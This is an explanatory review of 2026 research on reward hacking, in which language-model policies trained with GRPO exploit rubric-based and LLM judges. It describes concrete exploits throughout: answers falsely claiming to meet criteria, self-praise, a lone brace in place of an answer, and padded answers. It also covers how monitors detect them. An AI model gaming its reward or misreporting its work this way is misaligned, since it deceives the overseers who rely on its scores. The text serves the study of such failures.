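In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for about 475 steps. In both medicine and science, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, the same model that policies fooled in the March 2026 experiment. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between the panel's scores and the judge's comes from how they applied the criteria.

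Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and when it disagreed, it had usually credited a criterion that the majority rejected. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

To track how this generosity affected training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one. Here is an invented example for a question about a sprained ankle.

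| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel judges who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises resting the ankle | 5 | Not credited | Credited | 3 of 3 |
| Says when an X-ray is needed, and why | 4 | Not credited | Credited | 0 of 3 |
| Names two suitable painkillers | 3 | Not credited | Credited | 1 of 3 |
| Says how long healing takes | 2 | Credited | Credited | 3 of 3 |

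The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 12. The panel unanimously rejects only the X-ray criterion, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 7/12, or 58%. The training judge's score has risen from 2/14 to 14/14.

| Subject | Exploitation rate with GPT-4o-mini | Exploitation rate with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rises from 39% to 65% | Stays between 15% and 21% |
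| Science | Rises from 63% to 75% | Stays between 19% and 28% |

Larger policies did no better on this measure. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate can rise without the policy learning new ways to exploit the judge. It covers only new credits, so criteria the policy can actually meet drop out once it has learned them. The remaining criteria are harder, so any new credit is more likely to be a mistake. The mix of mistakes supports this explanation, because it hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues used other models to describe and sort 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. In 36% of them, the judge had accepted part of a criterion that asked for several things. In 35%, it had credited something that the answer never stated or supported, and in 29% it had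 accepted a related point or a mere mention of the topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix was nearly the same for both judges.

The rate also excludes criteria that the policy stops meeting, so a high rate doesn't show that the gold score is falling. The panel's score seems to have leveled off rather than collapsed in both domains. In the medical run with the weak judge, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35.

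Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded answers to 1,000 of its prompts at regular checkpoints. In training with the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, though its table gives 19%. With the strong judge, the score peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The decline under the weak judge is small and comes from a single run, but all five checkpoints after the peak scored below it.

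### A stopping signal without a panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities. They gave the current policy the rubric and sampled answers from it. Then they measured how probable those answers were under the same policy with and without the rubric in its prompt. The self-internalization gap is

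Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

If the answers' log-probability averages −0.9 nats per token with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to 0 means the policy answers much as it would if it could see the rubric. With its sign flipped, the gap estimates the KL distance per token between answering with the rubric and answering without it.

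With both weak judges, the gap came closest to 0 partway through training and then stalled or widened again. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it could not serve as a similar warning. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The gap and the panel's score correlated at between 0.91 and 0.97, though any two curves that rise and level off will correlate strongly.

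Rubric-guided answers make a good target because the panel scores them much higher. When the untrained medical model could see the rubric, the panel gave its answers 0.75, about twice the best score the trained policy reached without seeing it. But stopping at the right time had little practical benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

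The gap also can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out, because the policy writes the target answers to satisfy the rubric. With the strong judges, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but in one of those runs the panel judges preferred the untrained model when they compared answers without the rubric.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

That run was the medical one with gpt-oss-120b. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the final policy with the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of them when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. (The published counts, which exclude ties, give 86% and 82%.) The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

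| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A more accurate judge can't fix this, because the rubric has gaps. About 90% of its weight rewards an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Suppose a rubric has nine one-point criteria for items to mention and one for making no false claims. An answer that adds four of those items and one false claim gains three points overall. The trained policy's answers were almost three times as long as the untrained model's, and they met 60% of the safety-disclaimer criteria by weight, up from 26%.

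The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the reversal, because the judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. People might care less about length, or more about completeness. The result was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's answers grew less. There, the panel preferred the untrained model in 57% of untied comparisons, and the average overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

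The overall rating fell with both judges, but less with the strong one. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

#### Missing criteria or the way they add up?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a September follow-up, found the reversal again in medicine with a different policy and training judge. In its example, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians wrote for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

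The study used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade a policy on HealthBench's detailed rubrics ("coverage") and on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on ("appropriateness"). Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the training with regular checkpoints, most of the decline in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

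The researchers blame the usual practice of adding up points for each criterion, which lets an answer make up for a missed emergency with several easy points. When they grouped the same criteria and awarded a group's points only if an answer met every criterion in it, appropriateness after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0. Capping answers at half the usual maximum length barely helped, giving 27.1.

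But the study also tested a remedy for missing criteria. It added one criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, and this raised appropriateness to 34.2. Each repair recovered roughly a third of the loss, so the results support both explanations. Combining the added criterion with rewritten groups of criteria raised the score to 43.1, still below the untrained model's.

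The choice of reference judge mattered even more in science. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 1% of the pairs on which it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have favored the trained model's answers because they were more complete, even though they were longer. A researcher who used only one of these judges could have reported a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the judge.

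### Two scores every 20 steps

The other Scale AI study, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), shows a clearer rise and fall. It trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both graded answers to held-out questions. The medical test used the hard subset of HealthBench, and the science test used 368 research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark.

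In medicine, the scores that Claude and GPT-4o-mini gave the 8-billion-parameter policy rose together at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% at step 600.

This fall of almost 22 points is much larger than the slight dip that Mahmoud and colleagues found in science with the same training judge. The policies, training settings, test questions and gold judges all differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The answers had certainly deteriorated by late in the science run, when they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the maximum length.

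#### Can a biased gold judge bend the curve?

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge, Claude, can't explain the fall in its score. If Claude scored every answer 5 points too low, its curve would be 5 points lower, but the peak would stay at the same step and the fall would be just as large. A fixed bias in GPT-4o-mini also couldn't make its score rise while Claude's fell.

This argument works only if the error is the same for every answer, though. Even if a judge's standards never change, its average error can grow during training because the answers change. Suppose Claude takes 10 points off any answer that opens with a bulleted summary, and people don't mind such summaries. If the share of answers with one rises from 10% to 90%, Claude's average score falls by 8 points while people see no decline. In the March 2026 experiment, the fooled reference judge's error grew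 in the opposite direction, in the policy's favor.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer other evidence, including the template-like answers and a breakdown by criterion. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited the science policy with 89.5% of the criteria and Claude credited it with 46.0%. Claude almost never credited a criterion that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. The collapse in science is too large, and the answers too obviously poor, to be explained by Claude's grading preferences. The drop of about 3 points in medicine is less certain.

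### What dropping criteria does

In ordinary rubric training, a policy that finds an easy way to satisfy a criterion such as "is well organized" earns points for it at every step. Rubric dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. All answers to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. Tests always use the full rubric.

Suppose an answer leads its group's average by 4 points, all from one criterion. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the lead becomes either 4 or 0 and averages 2. If the lead instead comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, it also averages 2, but it disappears completely only one time in 16. In general, with a drop probability of f and leads of a₁, a₂ and so on from the individual criteria, the variance of the total lead is

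f(1 − f)(a₁² + a₂² + …),

which is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

An improvement on many criteria therefore gives a steadier training signal than a trick that satisfies only one. But the trick still raises the average reward. If the responses in a group differ on only one criterion, GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the full advantage whenever that criterion is kept. Dropping the criterion half the time should slow the policy's learning of the trick but not prevent it.

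The results for the 8-billion-parameter policy are consistent with this. The first two score columns are Claude's averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science | Science, fall from peak to step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores in medicine and raised those in science by about 2 points. Its main benefit was that scores declined more slowly, and this benefit persisted when Yang and colleagues extended training to two passes through the data. In medicine, dropping about 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

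Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two subjects and three model sizes.

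Most of these comparisons rest on one run per setting. For the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, dropping about 50% of criteria individually gave an average gold score of 26.2%, 3 points above the run without dropout. A second run with the same settings scored only 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. The gains in medicine could therefore easily be chance, but the improvements in science are larger and more consistent.

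Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for false claims, and it doesn't make the judge much harder to fool. In the 8-billion-parameter medical runs, the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected made up 40.4% of all criteria without dropout and 37.2% with about half the criteria dropped.

#### Grading the same answers again

Sometimes the judge's instructions are at fault. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that learned to claim that its answers met the rubric. When asked for a physics derivation, it gave none but wrote that its answer covered the full derivation and met the criteria, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks for the derivation. Keyword matching flagged similar claims in 75% of its answers. When the same judge re-marked the flagged answers with instructions not to credit such claims and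 to quote supporting text, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of a policy prepared differently before reinforcement learning barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

So the judge could catch the trick, at least once its instructions described it. Adding that description worked better than the attempts to warn gpt-oss-120b about invented refusal rules, and it is an easy way to check any finished run. But it only catches tricks that somebody has already noticed, and a policy trained against the stricter instructions might learn others.

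### How closely the reference judges match people

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They calculated F1 separately for criteria the experts passed and those they failed, then averaged the two into a macro-F1, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
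| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

Scores of about 80 are within the range of agreement between human experts on similar tasks. But the answers in this test came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the rubrics differed from those used in training. The test doesn't show that the panel would match experts on answers the policies produced late in training, after hundreds of steps of optimization against a judge.

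The table also makes the exploitation rate harder to interpret. The strong training judge, gpt-oss-120b, matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. When the panel rejects a criterion that gpt-oss-120b credits, these results don't show which is right, so some of the 15% to 28% "exploitation" under that judge may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on what people would find, because all three panel judges must reject a criterion for it to count. To establish that bound, they would need to know how often experts overrule a unanimous rejection, which an F1 score doesn't measure.

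The other reference judges have similar gaps. Yang and colleagues report no comparison between Claude's marks and people's. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65), but this was measured on HealthBench's own collection of answers. Wang and colleagues, who injected biases into judges, did check answers from their own training runs. Two of the researchers rescored answers from 24 checkpoints, and their scores differed from the unbiased judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is fairly close, but a pooled figure like this could hide an error that grew during training.

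In two studies, experts preferred rubric-trained policies to the original models, a more encouraging result than the panel's reversal. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated medical consultations. Board-certified clinicians, who didn't know which model was which, preferred the trained version in 87.6% of 97 cases. The reward scored communication as well as medical quality and penalized safety failures, which may have closed some of the gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their rubrics. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans in 70% of comparisons, and the plans' average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

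Rubric training can therefore produce a model that experts prefer to the original, though both studies tested only the finished model.

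## When exploitation of a judge begins

Three experiments from 2026 measured when a policy starts to exploit its judge. One used a judge's score as the gold standard, and the other two used programs that check the final answers to mathematics problems. The experiments can show when a policy first made sustained gains from a judge's errors, but not when people would have noticed a decline, because none of them had people score the policy's answers during training.

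The onset of exploitation ranges from about 20 training steps to almost 500. A good part of this variation seems to come from how often the policy happens on an error that the judge rewards.

### A bias planted in the judge

In an ordinary judge's score, nobody can separate the bias from true quality and noise. Wang and colleagues therefore built a training environment, CHERRL, in which they know the bias because they put it there. It uses two copies of Qwen3.5-27B. One grades the answer against a rubric, and the other only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

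reward = clean score + α × b,

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the main runs α is 0.5 and the clean score runs from 0 to 1, so a mediocre answer with the feature (0.6 + 0.5) beats a perfect answer without it.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Each of the eight runs rewarded one feature: particular words, a fixed format, a warm closing phrase or self-praise.

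The researchers count exploitation as having begun when two measures have both crossed their thresholds: the gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of the highest-reward answers that have the feature. A gap of 0.10 means that about a fifth of all answers receive the bonus. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result.

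| Run | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature appearing in good answers with the odds of it appearing in bad ones, over the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. Suppose 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones contain self-praise. The odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 for good answers and 0.17/0.83 = 0.20 for bad ones, which gives a ratio of about 0.54.

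Features with lower ratios generally took longer to catch on. Wang and colleagues explain that training reinforces a feature incidentally if it tends to come with good answers, whereas a feature that comes with bad answers has to make up for their lower clean scores. The rank correlation between the ratio and the onset is −0.83, but with six runs a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. It also depends heavily on the two self-praise runs. Among the other four, the correlation is only −0.4, and the onsets still range from step 68 to step 301.

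A larger bonus also makes exploitation begin earlier, though the effect varies by feature. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for particular words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70, but moved the onset for the fixed format on VerInstruct only from step 316 to step 262. The format may be hard for Qwen3-4B to produce, since it did so in only 66% of attempts when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

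No hacking appeared in two runs, the warm closing on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features are so rare on those tasks that the policy hardly ever received the bonus. That is plausible, because GRPO can't reinforce a feature that none of the sampled answers has, but longer runs might have produced hacking.

Earlier onset did not mean more damage. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the policy's benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4. The run with the earliest onset, at step 68, still ended at 43.2, while the self-praise run, with onset at step 460, ended at 36.1. On VerInstruct, self-praise again had the latest onset and the lowest final score on the matching benchmark. These are single runs, but they are a good reason not to use the onset step to predict how much damage a run will suffer.

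#### The blinded audit

Five of the researchers checked whether readers can see the features in the answers. They labeled 120 answers from four of the runs, with equal numbers from before, around and after the onset. They didn't know which step an answer came from or what reward it had received. They gave each answer a 0 if the feature was absent, a 1 if it was weak and a 2 if it dominated the answer. On average, two researchers gave the same label 85.1% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha for the whole set was 0.897.

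The agreement is high, but all five knew which feature to look for, so the audit shows that people can reliably recognize these features once told about them. The published figures don't show how the labels changed from one period to the next, so they don't confirm the onset steps. Nobody rated whether the answers had become worse.

#### Finding the onset without knowing the bias

A developer who trains against an ordinary judge has no list of the judge's biases. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, answers and rewards in a training log, compares early answers with late ones, and looks for a shortcut that has become more common. Its best version's estimates were off from the reference onset by 20 steps on average, and it cost about five cents per run. Most of the error came from the fixed-format run, where the hacking grew so gradually that the agent's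 estimate, step 383, was still within the range of plausible onsets.

Simpler monitors that read a few answers from each sampled step in isolation raised no alarm in three of the six runs, probably because a warm closing phrase is suspicious only when it appears in many answers. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Counting wrongly rewarded answers

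CHERRL's hidden bonus goes to every answer in which the second judge detects the feature. An ordinary judge accepts a given trick only some of the time, and the policy may hardly ever try it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two rates in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that show the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

The runs sample 256 answers per step. If 2% of them show a pattern and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, the judge wrongly rewards about three answers per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.61).

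In the main runs, patterns had received between 234 and 804 such rewards by the time exploitation began. At a constant three per step, that would take between about 75 and 260 steps. In practice it takes fewer steps, because every reward makes the pattern more common. The researchers' fitted formula, log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x for onset step t and exposure x, gives about 87 steps for this example. Three later runs with exposures between 3.2 and 3.4 reached onset sooner, at steps 50 to 60. The coefficient of about −1 means doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset.

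The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for 300 steps against judges that compare its answer with a reference solution. The patterns that exploit these judges are crude. One is a single opening brace in place of the answer, which some of the judges accept on most problems.

Without training on examples of them, the policy almost never produced such answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns under study. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, and the fitted formula would put the onset more than 10,000 steps away. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it explains why the researchers added the patterns to the policy's fine-tuning examples before reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows what happens after a policy has learned the patterns, but not how it would come to learn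 them without those examples.

#### What exposure predicted

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified this pattern in 6 of the 12, and the policy's rate of producing the patterns did so in 2.

Six further runs tested the product directly. Each started from a policy with only two added patterns, chosen so that exposure would disagree with one of its two factors. Two of these runs looked like this before training:

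| Run and pattern | Share of answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, pattern A | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Run 1, pattern B | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Run 2, pattern B | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Run 2, pattern C | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six cases. The researchers had recorded them before training, along with a window for each onset, and every onset fell inside its window. However, all six onsets came before the middle of their windows, so the formula is better at ranking patterns than at predicting exact timing.

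A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a much worse guide to exploitation. Fine-tuning one judge raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%. But on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three random seeds and the original with only one, because the fine-tuned judge accepted more of the crude patterns.

Exposure also predicts little about what happens after the first exploit. In several runs another pattern took over later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers in a group use the same trick, a new trick spreads only if it works better.

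#### Why the problems had to be hard

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. It never began on easy problems, which the policy solved five to seven times in eight, even at exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO's way of computing advantages probably explains this. Suppose a judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so an accepted answer has an advantage of

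(1 − q)/√(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of 1.9. They accepted about 64% of answers to easy problems, which gave an advantage of 0.7. Each successful trick therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

The judge also has to accept a trick more often than the policy's honest attempts. A trick that the judge accepts 61% of the time does far better than average when only 20% of answers pass, but slightly worse than average when 64% do. Adjusting exposure for this helped Lyu and colleagues identify which patterns would stay dormant. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

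#### The training recipe

How often a policy hacks before training doesn't by itself determine when hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 runs in which a policy could exploit loopholes in coding tasks, with no language-model judge involved. They defined onset as the first step at which half of the answers were hacks. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes reached onset later than one that rarely did. The learning rate, the number of answers per prompt and the order of the prompts all affected when onset occurred. They could train for 96.6% longer before onset by putting the same tasks in a better order.

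Chance also affects when exploitation begins. Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more with identical settings, and were off by 24% on average. Single-run onsets like those in CHERRL could easily change by that much in a repeat.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

A better judge should delay exploitation, but "better" could mean better in absolute terms or better relative to the policy. The distinction matters for developers who plan to use an older model as the judge when training each new one, because the judge would fall further behind as the policy improves.

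Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed, prompted judge. With an answer checker as the gold standard, the policy's accuracy on new problems rose to about 73% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. When a second copy of the policy argued against each solution before the judge decided, accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed close to that level for many more steps.

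Kenton and colleagues also found that the policy hacked an even weaker judge faster. But using a weaker judge with the same policy both lowers the judge's ability and puts it further behind the policy. An experiment has to vary both models to separate these effects.

Wang (2026), who did not work on CHERRL, did this on a small scale in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* He trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using eight judges in 12 combinations. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward came from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No".

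These judges made many mistakes from the start, accepting between 16% and 56% of wrong answers. The onset measure therefore tracks how much of the remaining room for error the policy has used up:

h = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share at the start)/(1 − share at the start).

Onset is the first step at which h stays at or above 0.5 for two consecutive five-step windows. If a judge accepts 26% of wrong answers at the start, h reaches 0.5 when the judge accepts 63% of them.

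| Judge | Onset, 0.5B policy | Onset, 1.5B policy | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Not tested | 30 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 19 | 21 | 99% and 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 26 | 37 | 86% and 78% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 192 | 90 | 47% and 54% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 39 | 46 | 91% and 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 44 | Not tested | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 19 | Not tested | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 25 | Not tested | 89% |

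Where the last column has two figures, the first is for the 0.5B policy and the second is for the 1.5B policy. The onset of 192 is an estimate from a statistical model, because three of the four runs ended before reaching the threshold.

The most informative comparison is between the 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge and the 1.5B policy with the 7B Qwen judge. The 0.5B policy began exploiting its judge about 3.5 times sooner, even though that judge had the larger lead over its policy in both size and measured skill. The judge's lead therefore does not by itself determine when exploitation begins. A similar pair of combinations gave the same result.

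Across all 12 combinations, the better a judge was at scoring correct answers above wrong ones, the less thoroughly the policy tended to fool it in the end (rank correlation −0.69). The time until exploitation began had a correlation of 0.51 with this ability and 0.15 with the judge's lead. With only 12 combinations, the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. Wang concludes that the data can't formally separate the two explanations.

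The judge's model family mattered at least as much as its size. With the same small policy, exploitation began after about 25 steps for the 7B OLMo judge, no later than for the 3B Qwen judge and far earlier than for the 7B Qwen judge.

This design barely tests the case that worried Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is clearly weaker than its policy. The only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did, and the policy did not fool that judge any earlier than it fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge.

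#### Exploitation without a rise in quality

Wang's policies exploited their judges without first improving much. No combination of policy and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points on average. With the weakest judges, accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge was the problem for that policy. The smaller policy made no clear progress with either reward.

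The accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose and then fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang examined the rise in four combinations and found that the policy was mostly giving its single most likely answer more consistently, not solving more problems. With a lower threshold of h = 0.3, exploitation began before this accuracy peaked in 33 of 42 runs. This supports treating the onset of exploitation and the gold peak as separate events, and it means that a developer who waits for quality to fall will usually notice exploitation late.

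These exploits would also be harder to spot than a lone brace, because the policies had mostly learned to write fluent solutions with one ordinary mistake, which no list of known tricks would catch. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted it.

### Training steps and KL distance as clocks

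Most of these onsets are measured in training steps, which are hard to compare between experiments. Lyu and colleagues sample 256 answers per step and Wang samples 64, so step 50 in Lyu's experiment comes after 12,800 answers and step 26 in Wang's comes after about 1,700. Wang's learning rate is also three times as high. The same problem affects the gold peaks in rubric training, the late surge in scores under reasoning judges, and the early plateau in human grades for revised essays, where a "step" is a complete rewrite.

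KL distance would be a better measure of how far optimization has gone, but few of these experiments report it. In the runs by Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This would be expected if each update moves the policy by about the same amount in about the same direction, because for small changes the KL distance is proportional to the square of the total movement. The square root of the KL distance, d, then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

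Within one run, if exploitation begins at step 100 and the gold score peaks at step 300, the onset comes at a third of the peak's d and a ninth of its KL distance. A single measurement of KL distance is enough to estimate it at the run's other steps. For example, a run that has reached 4 nats by step 200 should have been at about 0.5 nats at step 68 and should reach about 23 nats by step 478.

Without such a measurement, KL distance can't be calculated from the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy had moved less after the same number of steps. The square rule also fails under a strong KL penalty, which eventually stops the policy from moving. Since the rule comes from PPO runs against reward models, it may not describe GRPO runs against judges.

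Wang measured both clocks in some runs. These are the onsets at the lower threshold for the two combinations compared above.

| Measure at onset | 0.5B policy, 3B Qwen judge | 1.5B policy, 7B Qwen judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 17 | 45 | 2.6 |
| KL distance | 5.0–7.3 nats | 13.5–15.8 nats | 2.3 |
| d | 2.2–2.7 | 3.7–4.0 | 1.5 |

If both policies had moved at the same pace, a ratio of 2.6 in steps would mean a ratio of 6.6 in KL distance under the square rule. The actual ratio was 2.3, so the smaller policy evidently moved faster, which fits what Gao and colleagues saw. But policy size can't be the whole explanation. In Wang's earliest runs, onset took about 3 to 4.5 times as many steps with the 7B Qwen judge as with the 1.5B one. The square rule predicts that the KL distance at onset would be at least 9 times as large, but it was only about 2.5 times as large. Either the KL distance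 grew more slowly than the square of the steps, or the policy moved away from its starting point faster with the weaker judge.

Converting these distances into an equivalent best-of-n would be even less meaningful, because KL distance is not suited to comparing different methods. By the usual formula, 13.5 to 15.8 nats would correspond to choosing the best of roughly 2 million to 20 million answers.

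The number of wrongly rewarded answers may better indicate when exploitation will begin. For Wang's runs, one can estimate the number per step by multiplying the answers per step by the share that were wrong and by the share of those wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start. For the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, that gives 64 × 0.76 × 0.265, or about 13 per step, for a total of about 220 by the onset at step 17. The same calculation for all 12 combinations gives totals between about 220 and 610, close to the 234 to 804 that Lyu and colleagues counted with different judges and much cruder exploits.

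The match could be a coincidence. Wang's judges gave graded rewards instead of accepting or rejecting answers, the two experiments define onset differently, and the estimate does not account for the rise in acceptance during training. The range is also only slightly narrower, in relative terms, than the range of 13 to 49 steps. But a developer can make this estimate before training, from a few thousand sampled answers with known solutions.
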